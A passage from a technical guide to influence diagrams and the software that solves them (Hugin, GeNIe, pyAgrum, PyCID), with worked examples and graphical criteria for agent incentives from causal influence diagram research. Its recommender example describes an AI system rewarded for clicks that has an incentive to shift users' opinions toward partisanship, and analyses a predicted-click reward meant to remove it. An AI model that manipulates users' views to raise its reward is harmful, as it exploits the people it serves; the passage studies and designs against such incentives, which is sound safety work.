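Hugin rescales the numbers in each column to add up to 1 when the model runs, so users can enter raw counts. The rescaling can also hide typing errors. Someone who means to enter 0.8 and 0.2 but types 0.8 and 0.1 gets probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11, with no error message.

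Hugin can fill in a table from a formula, an if-then-else rule or a standard probability distribution, so users don't have to type every one. The node's values must be numbers or intervals. If the user chooses the "labelled" type, Hugin treats the value 3 as a name and can't do arithmetic with it. The intervals must leave no gaps, and for a normal distribution they must extend to infinity in both directions. Hugin also has truly continuous nodes, but Uusitalo quotes the manual's rule that they cannot appear in a network with decision or utility nodes. In such networks, Hugin users must therefore choose how to divide continuous variables into bins, as PyCID users do.

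Users can spot a misplaced arrow more quickly when they draw a model, as in Hugin or GeNIe, than when they write it in code. Code is better for repetitive models because a short loop can generate the arrows for fifty time steps.

pyAgrum has the quickest notation for a small graph. It marks decisions with an asterisk and utilities with a dollar sign, so `gum.fastID("A->*P->$Ac;A->$Ac")` enters the whole grade diagram. The command also fills the tables with random numbers, and a user who forgets to replace one will get an answer based on noise.

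None of these programs can check whether an arrow is causal. PyCID would accept the garden sprinkler model with its arrow reversed and give the wrong answer about the effect of turning the sprinkler on.

### Generating random models

PyCID's command for random diagrams takes the user's constraints as arguments. Fox and colleagues give an example with these settings:

```python
cid = pycid.random_cid(
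    max_resampling_attempts=100,
    number_of_nodes=10,
    edge_density=0.4,
    max_in_degree=5,
    number_of_decisions=2,
    number_of_utilities=3,
    sufficient_recall=False,
    add_cpds=False,
)
```

A graph with ten nodes and no loops has at most 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 arrows, so a density of 0.4 means about 18. No node may have more than five parents. With `add_cpds=True`, PyCID also gives each chance and utility node a random table and each decision a list of actions. Setting `sufficient_recall=True` restricts the results to diagrams in which an agent can optimise its decisions one at a time in some order. A similar command, `random_macid`, generates games.

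To look for a counterexample, a researcher writes a function that tests the conjecture on one model and runs it on thousands of random models. A single failure refutes the conjecture, and the researcher can then delete nodes from the failing model until only those needed for the failure remain. Finding no failures is limited evidence for the conjecture, because random tables almost never contain exact ties or effects that cancel exactly, as they do in the grade example, and the search can easily miss counterexamples that depend on them.

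PyCID finds suitable diagrams by rejection sampling, generating graphs until one meets the user's constraints. If 1% of graphs pass, a search takes 100 attempts on average. At that rate, a search limited to 100 attempts fails about 37% of the time, and one limited to 500 fails less than 1% of the time.

Some requests can never succeed. If no node may have more than five parents, a ten-node graph can have at most 35 arrows, but a density of 0.9 requires about 40. PyCID will use up all its attempts without finding a graph that meets both conditions.

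The limit on attempts should prevent endless searches, but it may not always do so. PyCID developer Eric Langlois reported in 2021 or earlier that "random_cids sometimes hangs forever", and the report was still open in Ecosyste.ms' list from mid-2024. For long searches, it is safer to set a time limit outside PyCID and save each result as it arrives.

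## Computing the best policy for one decision-maker

Once a model's probabilities and utilities are specified, the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility. A program could try every policy, but even small models have hundreds, and larger ones have too many to check. Most solvers therefore work on one decision at a time, usually starting with the last.

### The oil wildcatter by hand

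A wildcatter, someone who drills for oil in unproven places, has to decide whether to drill at a site. The figures below come from Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, which adapts an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. The site is dry with probability 0.5, wet with 0.3 and soaking with 0.2. After drilling costs, a dry hole loses $70,000, a wet one earns $50,000 and a soaking one earns $200,000. Not drilling earns nothing. The wildcatter can first pay $10,000 for a seismic test, which shows no structure (a bad sign), an open structure (a fair one) or a closed structure (a good one).

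The diagram has two decision nodes, whether to test (T) and whether to drill (D), and two chance nodes, the amount of oil (O) and the test result (R). One utility node holds the cost of the test and another holds the payoff from drilling. R depends on O and T, and the wildcatter sees T and R before choosing D.

R needs a fourth value, "no result", because every variable in an influence diagram must have a value even if there is no test. Jensen and Nielsen (2011), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, say this works well for a single test but becomes unwieldy with several.

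In thousands of dollars, drilling without a test is worth

$$0.5\times(-70)+0.3\times 50+0.2\times 200=20$$

If the wildcatter tests first, the best choice depends on the result.

| Test result | Probability | Chance that the site is dry | Average payoff from drilling | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.41 | 0.73 | −30.5 | Don't drill |
| Open structure | 0.35 | 0.43 | 32.9 | Drill |
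| Closed structure | 0.24 | 0.21 | 87.5 | Drill |

Drilling unless the test finds no structure is worth 0.35 × 32.9 + 0.24 × 87.5 = 32.5, or 22.5 after paying for the test. This is 2.5 more than drilling without testing. The gain comes from not drilling when the test finds no structure, which avoids an average loss of 0.41 × 30.5 = 12.5 at a cost of 10.

A script from the Bayes Net Toolbox, a MATLAB package, contains the same problem. In the copy that GeneNetwork hosts, the script runs two solvers and stops with an error unless both return 22.5.

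The drilling decision D has eight contexts (two values of T times four of R), so there are 2 × 2⁸ = 512 deterministic policies. Working backwards takes only nine comparisons, one for each context of D and one for T.

### What perfect recall contributes

The hand calculation worked out the drilling rule first and then the testing decision. This was possible because the wildcatter knows whether there was a test, and its result, when choosing whether to drill, so the reason for ordering the test no longer matters.

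In any diagram with perfect recall, the agent's earlier decision rules affect how often each context of the last decision arises, but not which action is best there. A solver can therefore work backwards, as Jensen and Nielsen describe. It finds the best rule for the last decision, turns that decision into a chance node with the rule as its probability table, and then does the same for the decision before it.

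For the wildcatter, the whole calculation fits in one line, which a solver works through from right to left:

$$\max_{T}\ \sum_{R}\ \max_{D}\ \sum_{O}\ \Pr(O)\,\Pr(R\mid O,T)\,\big[U_1(T)+U_2(O,D)\big]$$

Here U₁ is the cost of the test, as a negative number, and U₂ is the payoff from drilling. Each sum averages over something the wildcatter doesn't control, and each maximum is a choice. A solver can swap two neighbouring sums without changing the answer, but it generally can't swap a sum with a maximum. If it took the maximum over D before the sum over O, it would solve the problem for a wildcatter who knows how much oil there is before deciding whether to drill. Without a test, that wildcatter would drill only at wet and soaking sites and earn an average of 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55, instead of 20.

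### Removing nodes from the diagram

Analysts originally solved influence diagrams by unfolding them into decision trees. Ross Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986) showed how to solve the diagram directly, by removing nodes until only the value of the best policy is left. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) calls this method the first published algorithm for evaluating influence diagrams, but adds that many people still convert diagrams to trees.

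Shachter's later chapter, *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, restates the method. Applied to the wildcatter, it has five steps:

1. **Reverse the arrow from O to R.** The model gives the probability of each test result for a known amount of oil, but the wildcatter needs the probability of oil for a known result. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other.
2. **Remove O.** The solver averages the drilling payoff over the amounts of oil, which gives the −30.5, 32.9 and 87.5 in the table, and 20 if there was no test.
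3. **Remove D.** The solver picks the better action in each context and records the rule. This step is possible only now, because the payoff depends on nothing except D and things the wildcatter has observed.
4. **Remove R.** Averaging over the test results gives 32.5 with a test and 20 without.
5. **Add the two utility nodes together and remove T.** The totals are 22.5 with a test and 20 without, so the wildcatter should test.

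A solver can also delete any chance or decision node that has no children, because such a node can't affect the utility.

An arrow cannot be reversed if another path along the arrows leads from its first node to its second, because the reversed arrow would complete a loop. Reversal can also enlarge the tables, because each of the two nodes inherits the other's parents. In step 1, for example, O gains an arrow from T. In a large diagram, a few reversals can produce tables much bigger than any the user entered.

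### Passing messages on a strong junction tree

*From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer, 1994) shows how to organise the same sums and maxima so that each involves only a few variables. The method groups the variables into overlapping clusters, called cliques, and connects them in a tree.

To build the tree, a program first links every pair of variables that share a child, even if that child is a utility node, and then drops the utility nodes and the directions of the arrows. It ignores arrows into decision nodes at this stage, except to determine the order of events. The program then eliminates the variables one by one, starting with the chance variables nobody observes, then the last decision, then whatever the agent learned just before it, and so on back to the start. Before eliminating a variable, the program links all its remaining neighbours to one another.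 The variable and those neighbours form a clique, unless a larger clique already contains them all.

In the finished tree, any variable in two cliques is also in every clique on the path between them. The tree is "strong" if it has a root that gives a correct elimination order, in which the variables furthest from the root are eliminated first.

Each clique stores a probability table φ and a utility table ψ. Calculation starts at the outermost cliques and moves towards the root. Suppose clique L is about to send a message to its neighbour N, and S is the set of variables they share. The message consists of two tables:

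$$\phi_S=\mathop{\mathrm{M}}_{L\setminus S}\ \phi_L \qquad\qquad \psi_S=\mathop{\mathrm{M}}_{L\setminus S}\ \phi_L\,\psi_L$$

M stands for eliminating the variables in L that are not in N, latest first, by summing over chance variables and maximising over decisions. N then multiplies its probability table by φ_S and adds ψ_S/φ_S to its utility table. The division removes the probability weighting from the utilities in ψ_S, because N's utility table must hold plain averages. When every message has reached the root, eliminating the root's own variables gives the maximum expected utility. The best rule for each decision comes from whichever clique containing that decision is nearest the root.

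The example in the paper has four decisions and twelve chance variables. The tree has nine cliques, the largest with five variables. If every variable had two values, a single table covering all sixteen would have 65,536 entries, while the tables for the nine cliques would have 112 in total. The wildcatter's problem is too small to benefit, because all four of its variables end up in one clique.

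### Limited memory and single policy updating

Perfect recall can require a lot of computation. If an agent makes a yes-or-no observation and a yes-or-no choice every month and remembers everything, its twelfth decision has 2²³ contexts, or about 8.4 million. If it sees only the current month's observation, each decision has two contexts.

Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, introduced LIMIDs for such forgetful agents, along with a method called single policy updating:

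1. Start with some rule for every decision, preferably one that chooses at random.
2. Pick one decision and keep all the other rules fixed. In each of its contexts, switch to the action with the highest expected utility.
3. Do the same for every other decision. When a full round brings no improvement, stop.

If the method picks a single action in every context, it always stops, because no step can lower the expected utility and there are only finitely many deterministic policies.

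In the paper's example, a vet tests each of a breeder's pigs once a month for three months and can treat it for 100 Danish kroner. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. In the fourth month, a healthy pig sells for 1,000 kroner and a sick one for 300. The breeder keeps no records, so each treatment decision depends only on that month's test.

| Step | New rule | Expected income (kroner) |
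|---|---|---|
| Start | Treat at random every month | 644 |
| Update month 3 | Treat if the test is positive | 667 |
| Update month 2 | Treat if the test is positive | 690 |
| Update month 1 | Never treat | 727 |

A second round changes nothing. There are only 64 deterministic policies, and Lauritzen and Nilsson confirmed that none does better than 727. A breeder with complete records could earn 729, for instance by treating in month 2 only if both tests so far were positive. Keeping records is therefore worth only 2 kroner per pig.

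### When single policy updating finds the best policy

Single policy updating guarantees only that no change to a single rule will help. Changing two rules together might still help.

Suppose two agents share a payoff and can't communicate. They get 1 if both choose *a*, 2 if both choose *b*, and 0 otherwise. If the method starts with both choosing *a*, switching either agent alone to *b* lowers the payoff to 0, so the method stays at 1 although 2 is available. The same can happen with a single agent who makes both choices but forgets the first before making the second.

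A random start solves this case. If the second agent chooses at random, *b* is worth 1 to the first agent and *a* only 0.5, so both end up choosing *b*. But suppose the pair loses 2 whenever the first agent chooses *b* and the second chooses *a*. Against a random partner, *b* is now worth 0 to the first agent, while *a* is still worth 0.5. Updating the first agent and then the second makes both choose *a*, and the method gets stuck at 1 again.

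Lauritzen and Nilsson give a graphical condition under which a solver can't get stuck at a local optimum. They call a decision extremal if the variables the agent observes, together with the choice itself, d-separate the utilities it can affect from all other decisions and their observations. The best rule for an extremal decision doesn't depend on the rules for other decisions. A solver can find that rule, turn the decision into a chance node and look for another extremal decision. If it can continue until no decisions are left, the diagram is "soluble", and a single backward pass finds the best overall policy.

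All diagrams with perfect recall are soluble, and so are some without it. The two-agent game is not soluble, because each agent's best choice depends on the other's. Adding one information link, so that the second agent sees the first's choice, would make it soluble.

The guarantee also requires an initial policy that gives every action a positive probability. Without one, the solver can fail even on the wildcatter's problem, which has perfect recall. If the initial policy is never to test, no test results occur, so all drilling rules for those results have the same expected value, and the solver may store "drill whatever the test shows". Under that rule, testing costs 10 and changes nothing, so the solver keeps the policy of not testing. It stops at an expected value of 20, when the best policy achieves 22.5. If the initial policy tests half the time, the results do occur, and the solver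 finds the right rule for each.

For diagrams that aren't soluble, the method's results vary. In *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*, Nilsson and Höhle (2005) tested it on a robot that had ten moves to reach a goal in a maze, could sense only the walls next to it, and remembered nothing. They ran the method 500 times in each setting, updating the decisions in a new random order each time. In one maze, all the runs gave similar results. In the hardest maze, with perfect sensors and movement, the worst run produced a policy that reached the goal 45.5% of the time, while the best policy always reached it. The average was 95.6%, so repeating the method with different orders and keeping the best result is an easy precaution.

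One can also calculate how much a better policy could gain. Lauritzen and Nilsson added information links to the pig breeder's diagram, including one from the pig's true health in the previous month, until the diagram became soluble. More information can't reduce the best expected utility, so the new diagram's 732 is an upper limit for the original problem. The expected utility of 727 was therefore at most 5 below the best possible, and finding this limit doesn't require checking all 64 policies.

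### Using limited memory to solve ordinary diagrams faster

The method for forgetful agents is also useful for agents with perfect recall. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000) start by drawing all the information links that perfect recall implies. Then, working from the last decision to the first, they delete the links from observations that aren't requisite. An observation is requisite for a decision if the graph allows it to be useful given everything else the agent observes. These deletions don't change the maximum expected utility, and one backward pass of single policy updating solves the reduced diagram.

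The program also converts the smaller diagram into a junction tree, but it can eliminate variables in whatever order keeps the cliques small. In the paper's example, the largest clique has four variables, compared with six in the strong junction tree. If each variable has two values, the largest clique's table has 16 entries instead of 64.

*Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* (Madsen and Nilsson, 2001) compares three ways of passing messages and counts the arithmetic operations each needs to solve one small diagram with two-valued variables.

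| Scheme | How it handles messages | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Shafer-Shenoy | Keeps messages separate from the clique tables and recombines them when needed | 776 |
| HUGIN | Multiplies each message into the clique table and later divides out what it has already counted | 590 |
| Lazy propagation | Keeps the original small tables separate and multiplies them only when it must | 280 |

The 280 appears to be a mistake, because the paper's counts for lazy propagation (170 additions, 180 multiplications and 16 divisions) add up to 366. The ranking is the same with either total. One example can't show how large the differences would be in general, and operation counts leave out memory use and how well each method is programmed.

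The HUGIN scheme can't remove a decision rule from a clique table once it has multiplied the rule in. This makes it unsuitable for diagrams that aren't soluble, because they may need several rounds of updates.

### What Hugin, GeNIe, pyAgrum and PyCID do

**Hugin** used the strong junction tree in 1994, according to Jensen and colleagues. That method doesn't cover limited memory diagrams. Hugin probably uses single policy updating for those, given that Madsen worked for the company when he and Nilsson wrote their comparison.

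**GeNIe** has two algorithms. One calculates expected utilities for every combination of choices and observations. The other is faster because it finds only the best option for the next decision.

**pyAgrum** uses Shafer-Shenoy message passing, as the manual page pyAgrum's *Inference for Influence Diagram* explains. If `diagram` contains the wildcatter's model, these commands solve it with perfect recall:

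```python
solver = gum.ShaferShenoyLIMIDInference(diagram)
order = [diagram.idFromName(n) for n in ("T", "D")]
solver.addNoForgettingAssumption(order)
print(solver.isSolvable())
solver.makeInference()
print(solver.MEU())
print(solver.optimalDecision("D"))
```

`isSolvable` is worth running before every calculation, since the manual lists no command for repeated rounds of updating or random restarts. The `reducedLIMID` command returns the diagram after pyAgrum has deleted the useless links, so users can see which observations the solver kept.

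**PyCID** users call `cid.solve()`, as in the grade example. Users whose model has several decisions should first run `cid.sufficient_recall()`, which tests whether the agent can optimise those decisions one at a time. Sufficient recall is closely related to solubility.

If that test fails, `solve` may not return the best policy. The game with the extra penalty is a good way to check. A solver that compares whole policies will return 2, while one that improves a single rule at a time may return 1. An error message would show that PyCID does not accept such diagrams.

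For a small model, a reliable alternative is a short loop that stores each deterministic policy in turn, calls `expected_utility` and keeps the best policy. A single decision-maker never gains by randomising, so the loop can't miss a better policy. The game has only four policies to try, and the wildcatter's problem has 512.

### Checking a result

Two correct programs can return different policies when options tie in expected utility. If the seismic test cost 12.5 instead of 10, testing first and drilling straight away would each be worth 20. Shachter's method allows an arbitrary choice between tied options, and a rounding error can decide it. When comparing programs, it is therefore better to check the expected utilities first and look at the decision rules only if the utilities differ.

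Some differences involve contexts that never occur. Four of the wildcatter's eight contexts are contradictory, such as a closed-structure result without a test. According to the comments in the GeneNetwork script, its solvers recommend drilling in that context, but that recommendation is meaningless.

The context "no test, no result" is possible, but the best policy never reaches it because the wildcatter always tests. The script's hand-entered copy of that policy sets an arbitrary 50% chance of drilling there, which has no effect on the 22.5. If a user forces the wildcatter to skip the test, that entry determines the answer. The wildcatter earns 10 under the stored policy but would earn 20 by drilling. Before calculating an intervention's effect, users should check the policy's rule for any previously unreached context that the intervention can lead to.

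Solving the model in a second program is a good check on the solver, provided both programs make the same assumption about memory. A mismatch would show up in the pig breeder's problem, where the answer is 727 with limited memory and 729 with perfect recall, but not in the wildcatter's problem, where R alone shows whether there was a test.

Agreement between programs does not show that the model is correct, because if the user has left the same arrow out of both, they will give the same wrong answer. Working out one or two contexts by hand is more likely to expose that kind of mistake, especially if the person starts from a description of the problem instead of the diagram.

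## Finding the incentives that a diagram permits

Finding a best policy requires a full set of numbers, but a designer can check a diagram for incentives before choosing any of them. PyCID tests for four kinds of incentive: value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Everitt and colleagues proved a graphical criterion for each in diagrams with one decision, and a person can apply all four criteria to a small diagram by hand.

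### Definitions and criteria

| Incentive on a variable X | Meaning | Graphical criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could do better by observing X before it chooses | X is a requisite observation once the diagram has a link from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | Under every best policy, some change in X would change the decision | In the reduced diagram, a directed path leads from X to the decision |
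| Value of control | The agent could do better if it also chose how X gets its value | In the reduced diagram, a directed path leads from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects the agent's utility by way of X | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node |

A directed path follows every arrow forwards. To define requisite observations exactly, let Pa(D) be the variables that decision D observes and U(D) the utility nodes that D can affect. An observation X is *not* requisite if

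$$X \perp U(D)\ \mid\ \big(\mathrm{Pa}(D)\cup\{D\}\big)\setminus\{X\}$$

which means that the agent's choice and its other observations together d-separate X from the utility. The reduced diagram is what remains after deleting the information links from all observations that are not requisite.

The value-of-information test applies only to variables that the decision can't affect, since adding a link from an affected variable to the decision would create a loop. A variable can have value of control whether or not the decision can affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always gain from making its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. An instrumental control incentive requires that the decision can influence the variable.

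According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, older papers call value of information "observation incentive", value of control "intervention incentive", and instrumental control incentive "control incentive".

### The grade predictor, extended

Everitt and colleagues add race and gender to the grade example. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want to treat applicants differently by race or gender. In their hypothetical cohort, race (R) influences which high school a student attends (HS), the school determines the quality of education (E), and that quality determines the student's university grade (Gr). Gender (Ge) has no effect on any of these. The predictor takes high school and gender as inputs, and its accuracy (Ac) depends on the prediction (P) and the true grade.

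```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [("R", "HS"), ("HS", "E"), ("E", "Gr"), ("Gr", "Ac"),
     ("HS", "P"), ("Ge", "P"), ("P", "Ac")],
    decisions=["P"],
    utilities=["Ac"],
)
pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "P")   # HS, E, Gr
pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "P")    # R, HS
```

The comments show the results that Fox and colleagues report. To get the second list by hand:

1. **Test each observation.** For gender, the known variables are HS and P. Knowing P blocks the path Ge → P → Ac. The only other path is Ge → P ← HS → E → Gr → Ac. Two arrows meet at P, so knowing P opens the path there, but knowing HS blocks it at the next node. Gender is therefore not requisite. For high school, the known variables are Ge and P, and neither is on the path HS → E → Gr → Ac, so high school is requisite.
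2. **Delete the useless links.** Only Ge → P goes.
3. **Search for directed paths to the decision.** HS → P and R → HS → P are left, so high school and race admit a response incentive. Gender no longer has a path to the prediction.

For value of information, the user also has to test variables that the predictor doesn't have as inputs, by adding a link from each one to the predictor, one at a time. Education and grade pass because each has a path to accuracy that avoids HS and P. Race fails because every path from it to accuracy goes through HS or P.

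Race has a response incentive but no value of information. Once the applicant's school is known, race adds no information about the grade. But race affects which school an applicant attended, and if the school is useful for predicting the grade, an accurate predictor will treat applicants from different schools differently.

A decision is counterfactually unfair if changing a sensitive attribute, such as race, would have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues proved that every best policy is unfair in this sense exactly when the attribute has a response incentive. Under an earlier criterion, from Matt Kusner and colleagues in 2017, such unfairness is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. In the diagram, both race and gender have such a path, but only race can have a response incentive, so accuracy can require unfairness by race but never by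 gender.

The university can remove the incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor:

```python
cid.remove_edge("HS", "P")
```

No variable now admits a response incentive. But the predictor performs much worse in this small example. Its only remaining input is gender, which is useless, so it can do no better than predict the same grade for everyone. Race also gains value of information, because the school is no longer an input. If the university later adds an input that correlates with race, using it may improve the predictions and bring the unfairness back.

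Response incentives aren't always bad. As Everitt and colleagues point out, designers may want an AI system to have one on its shutdown button.

### The recommender under two rewards

The recommender from the first section sees only M, its model of the user, before it picks a post (P). M is requisite because the path M ← O → I → C connects it to clicks (C) through the user's original opinions (O) and influenced opinions (I). The reduced diagram is therefore the same as the original.

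To discourage manipulation, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks (PC) instead of actual clicks. A separately trained model predicts how many clicks the post will get, and this prediction is the recommender's utility. In the new diagram, PC has arrows from M and P but none from I.

| | Reward for actual clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of information** | O, M | M |
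| **Response incentive** | O, M | O, M |
| **Value of control** | O, M, I, C | O, M, PC |
| **Instrumental control incentive** | I, C | PC |

With the original reward, the path P → I → C gives the recommender a possible reason to influence opinions. With the new reward, no arrow leaves I, so changing opinions can't affect the recommender's reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to show posts that suit the user. PyCID also lists P among the instrumental control incentives because the path starts there, but it would list any decision that affects a utility.

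The result depends on how the developers train the click predictor, which has to predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If earlier posts had already shifted the opinions of the users in the training data, the predictions will include the effect of that shift, and the diagram needs another arrow. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on posts that users saw individually.

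Removing the incentive also doesn't stop the recommender from changing opinions. If M is partisan, the first section's numbers give a heated post 0.71 clicks on average, or 0.68 ignoring its effect on opinions, and a calm post 0.5. The heated post wins under either reward, and 5% of the users who see it still turn from moderate to partisan. The new reward changes the recommender's choice only if the calm post gets between 0.68 and 0.71 clicks. At 0.7, a recommender that maximises actual clicks picks the heated post, and one that maximises predicted clicks picks the calm one.

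Carey and colleagues later revised their paper under the title *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. The revision adds "impact incentives", which cover variables that an agent will affect whether or not it gains from doing so. They are more relevant to a designer worried about polarised users, but PyCID doesn't include a test for them.

### What a positive or negative answer means

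A positive answer means that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. To prove this for value of information, Everitt and colleagues showed how to choose such numbers for any diagram that passes the test. In the simplest case, the observation is a coin flip and the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up, so it earns 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 on average if it doesn't.

This construction is necessary because d-separation alone doesn't determine whether information is valuable. If X isn't d-separated from the utility, X can carry information about the utility, but that information may not change what the agent should do. In the umbrella problem from the Hugin exercises, the weather forecast is requisite, but it has no value because taking the umbrella is best whatever the forecast. Similarly, the recommender's M is useful at 80% accuracy, but if it were right less than two-thirds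 of the time, the heated post would be the best choice for everybody. PyCID would still list M, because the graph would be the same.

A negative answer holds for any probabilities and utilities, but only if the graph is right. If gender influences which school a student attends, perhaps because some schools are single-sex, the diagram needs the arrow Ge → HS. This arrow creates the path Ge → HS → P, and the diagram then admits a response incentive on gender. The missing arrows are therefore the most important ones to check before relying on a negative answer.

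Even with the right graph, finding no response incentive on gender means only that at least one optimal policy ignores gender. If two predictions are equally good for some applicants, another optimal policy could use gender to choose between them. A trained predictor also may not be optimal, and it can learn a chance correlation between gender and grades in its training data.

### Calculating the size of an incentive

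PyCID computes the numerical value of information as the maximum expected utility with the information link minus the maximum without it. Fox and colleagues print the command as `quantitatative_voi`, presumably a misspelling of `quantitative_voi`. For value of control, PyCID compares the original model with one where the agent also chooses how X depends on its parents.

The recommender's best policy gives 0.605 clicks. By hand, its incentives come to:

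| Variable | Value of information | Value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions (O) | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| Model of the user (M) | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Influenced opinions (I) | Not defined, since the post affects I | 0.195 |

Without M, the recommender would show everyone the heated post and get 0.575, so M is worth 0.03. If the recommender could see the original opinions, it would show the heated post only to real partisans and get 0.65, a gain of 0.045. Control over M is worth the same 0.045, because the recommender would use it to make M a perfect copy of O. Control over opinions is worth far more, because the recommender could make every user partisan, show only heated posts and get 0.8.

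In Hugin or GeNIe, users can find the value of information by solving the model twice, once with the information link and once without. For the wildcatter's seismic test, the expected utility is 32.5 with the link and 20 without, so the test result is worth 12.5.

For a single decision, it's enough to enter each possible observation in turn, note the best expected utility, and average the results, weighted by the probability of each observation. In the umbrella problem, a forecast of rain has probability 0.4, and the best option is then worth 59.85. A forecast of no rain has probability 0.6, and the best option is then worth −0.4. The average is 0.4 × 59.85 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 23.7. Taking the umbrella without a forecast is also worth 23.7, so the forecast adds no value. If the forecast were perfect, the average would be 38.4, so a perfect forecast would be worth 14.7.

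Computing the value of control also requires solving the model twice. The user changes the chance node into a decision node, keeps its incoming arrows and solves the model again. Each of the two decisions may depend only on the nodes with arrows into it, so the user must solve the model with limited memory rather than perfect recall.

### Why the other two are harder to measure

PyCID has no numerical versions of response incentives or instrumental control incentives. Fox and colleagues planned to add them, along with support for structural causal models. The request was still open in the mid-2024 list on Ecosyste.ms.

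In a structural causal model, each variable is a fixed function of its parents and a background variable, and the background variables supply all the randomness. Hammond and colleagues explain that we need this kind of model to answer questions about what would have happened to the same individual under different circumstances. Probability tables give only the proportions in a population, and two different structural models can have the same tables.

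The definition of a response incentive involves exactly this sort of question, since it compares the actual decision with the one the agent would have made if X had been different and all the background variables had stayed the same. Consider how many users would have received a different post if their original opinions had been different. The recommender's table shows only that M is right 80% of the time for each kind of user. There are at least two ways this could come about:

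- An error reverses the reading for 20% of users. Changing a user's opinions then always changes M, so 100% of users would have received a different post.
- M follows the true opinions of 60% of users, always reads "partisan" for another 20% and always reads "moderate" for the rest. Only 60% would have received a different post.

Both fit the same table, so no calculation from the table can choose between 60% and 100%.

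The definition of an instrumental control incentive combines two versions of events. For a decision *d*, let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if X took the value it would have had under *d*, while the decision stayed as the policy set it. The agent has the incentive in a decision context pa(D) if, for every best policy π, some *d* gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}(D)\big]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U\mid \mathrm{pa}(D)\big]$$

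When M is partisan and *d* is the calm post, the left side is 0.68 clicks and the right side is 0.71, and the 0.03 difference comes from changing opinions.

The tables are enough for this calculation because the post affects opinions directly, provided the background variables are independent of one another. Suppose instead that the post first changes the user's mood, which then affects both opinions and clicks. The calculation would need the same user's mood after a heated post and after a calm one, and a table of moods for each post doesn't show how those two moods are related. A general command therefore needs structural models, even though some diagrams don't.

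### Diagrams with several decisions

Many AI systems make a sequence of decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the value-of-information test to diagrams of such sequences, provided they have sufficient recall. The extended test uses Nilsson and Lauritzen's method of repeatedly deleting useless links until all the remaining links are requisite. The order of deletion doesn't affect the outcome. The paper's new result is that if a link from a chance node survives, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes that link valuable.

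The tests are repeated because removing one link can make another unnecessary. Suppose an agent reads a report (X), writes a summary (D₁) and then chooses an action (D₂) after seeing both the report and the summary. Its utility depends on the report and the action. At first, X → D₁ is requisite because the report affects the utility. D₁ → D₂ is not requisite, because the agent still has the report when it chooses the action. Once D₁ → D₂ is removed, the summary can't affect the utility, so X → D₁ fails the next test, and reading the report before writing the summary has no value.

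The proof is harder than for one decision because the agent can often make up at a later decision for information it lacked at an earlier one. Suppose the agent could see a coin before both D₁ and D₂, and earns 1 if D₂ names the side that came up. Seeing the coin before D₁ is then unnecessary. Van Merwijk and colleagues solve this problem with a reward that makes D₂ depend on D₁. The environment draws two hidden bits, numbered 0 and 1, and D₁ determines which one the agent sees before D₂. At D₂ the agent names one of the bits and states its value. It earns 1 if the value is right, and another 1 if the bit's number matches the coin. An agent that sees the coin before D₁ chooses to see the matching bit and earns 2. An agent that doesn't will choose the wrong bit half the time, and can average at most 1.75.

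The theorem doesn't cover an agent's memory of its own earlier choices. If D₁ and D₂ together determine the utility and nothing is random, the link D₁ → D₂ is requisite, but the agent can choose both actions in advance, so it doesn't need to remember the first.

Remembering a choice can be valuable when the agent forgets the observation behind it. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the agent sees a coin only before its first decision and has to name the side at its second. If the agent remembers its first choice, it can use that choice to record the side and earn 1, whereas otherwise it averages 0.5. This diagram lacks sufficient recall because the best rule for the second decision depends on how the first choice encoded the side.

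For such diagrams, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a test in 2020 that can prove some observations worthless, but nobody knows whether it finds every case that the graph allows. One part of the test has three conditions. Carey and colleagues proved that the first is necessary: if it fails for every observation in a diagram, and the diagram also passes the basic checks that carry over from single decisions, then each observation is valuable under some choice of numbers. It is not known whether the other two conditions are necessary. Much of the difficulty is that an earlier decision can pass on the fact that a later observation was supposed to supply. The proof deals with this by giving the earlier decision too few options to pass on everything.

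### Which programs handle several decisions

Van Merwijk and colleagues report adding their criterion to PyCID, but Fox and colleagues list only single-decision tests on the library's current page. A request for a value-of-information test for games was still open in mid-2024.

The report-and-summary diagram is a quick way to check an installed copy of `pycid`. If the nodes are named `X`, `D1`, `D2` and `U`, `pycid.admits_voi(cid, "D1", "X")` should return `False`. `True` would mean the program tests each link only once, and an error would suggest that it accepts only one decision.

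pyAgrum offers another route. If the diagram has sufficient recall, any link from a chance node that survives the `reducedLIMID` command can have value. To test a variable the agent doesn't observe, the user adds the link first.

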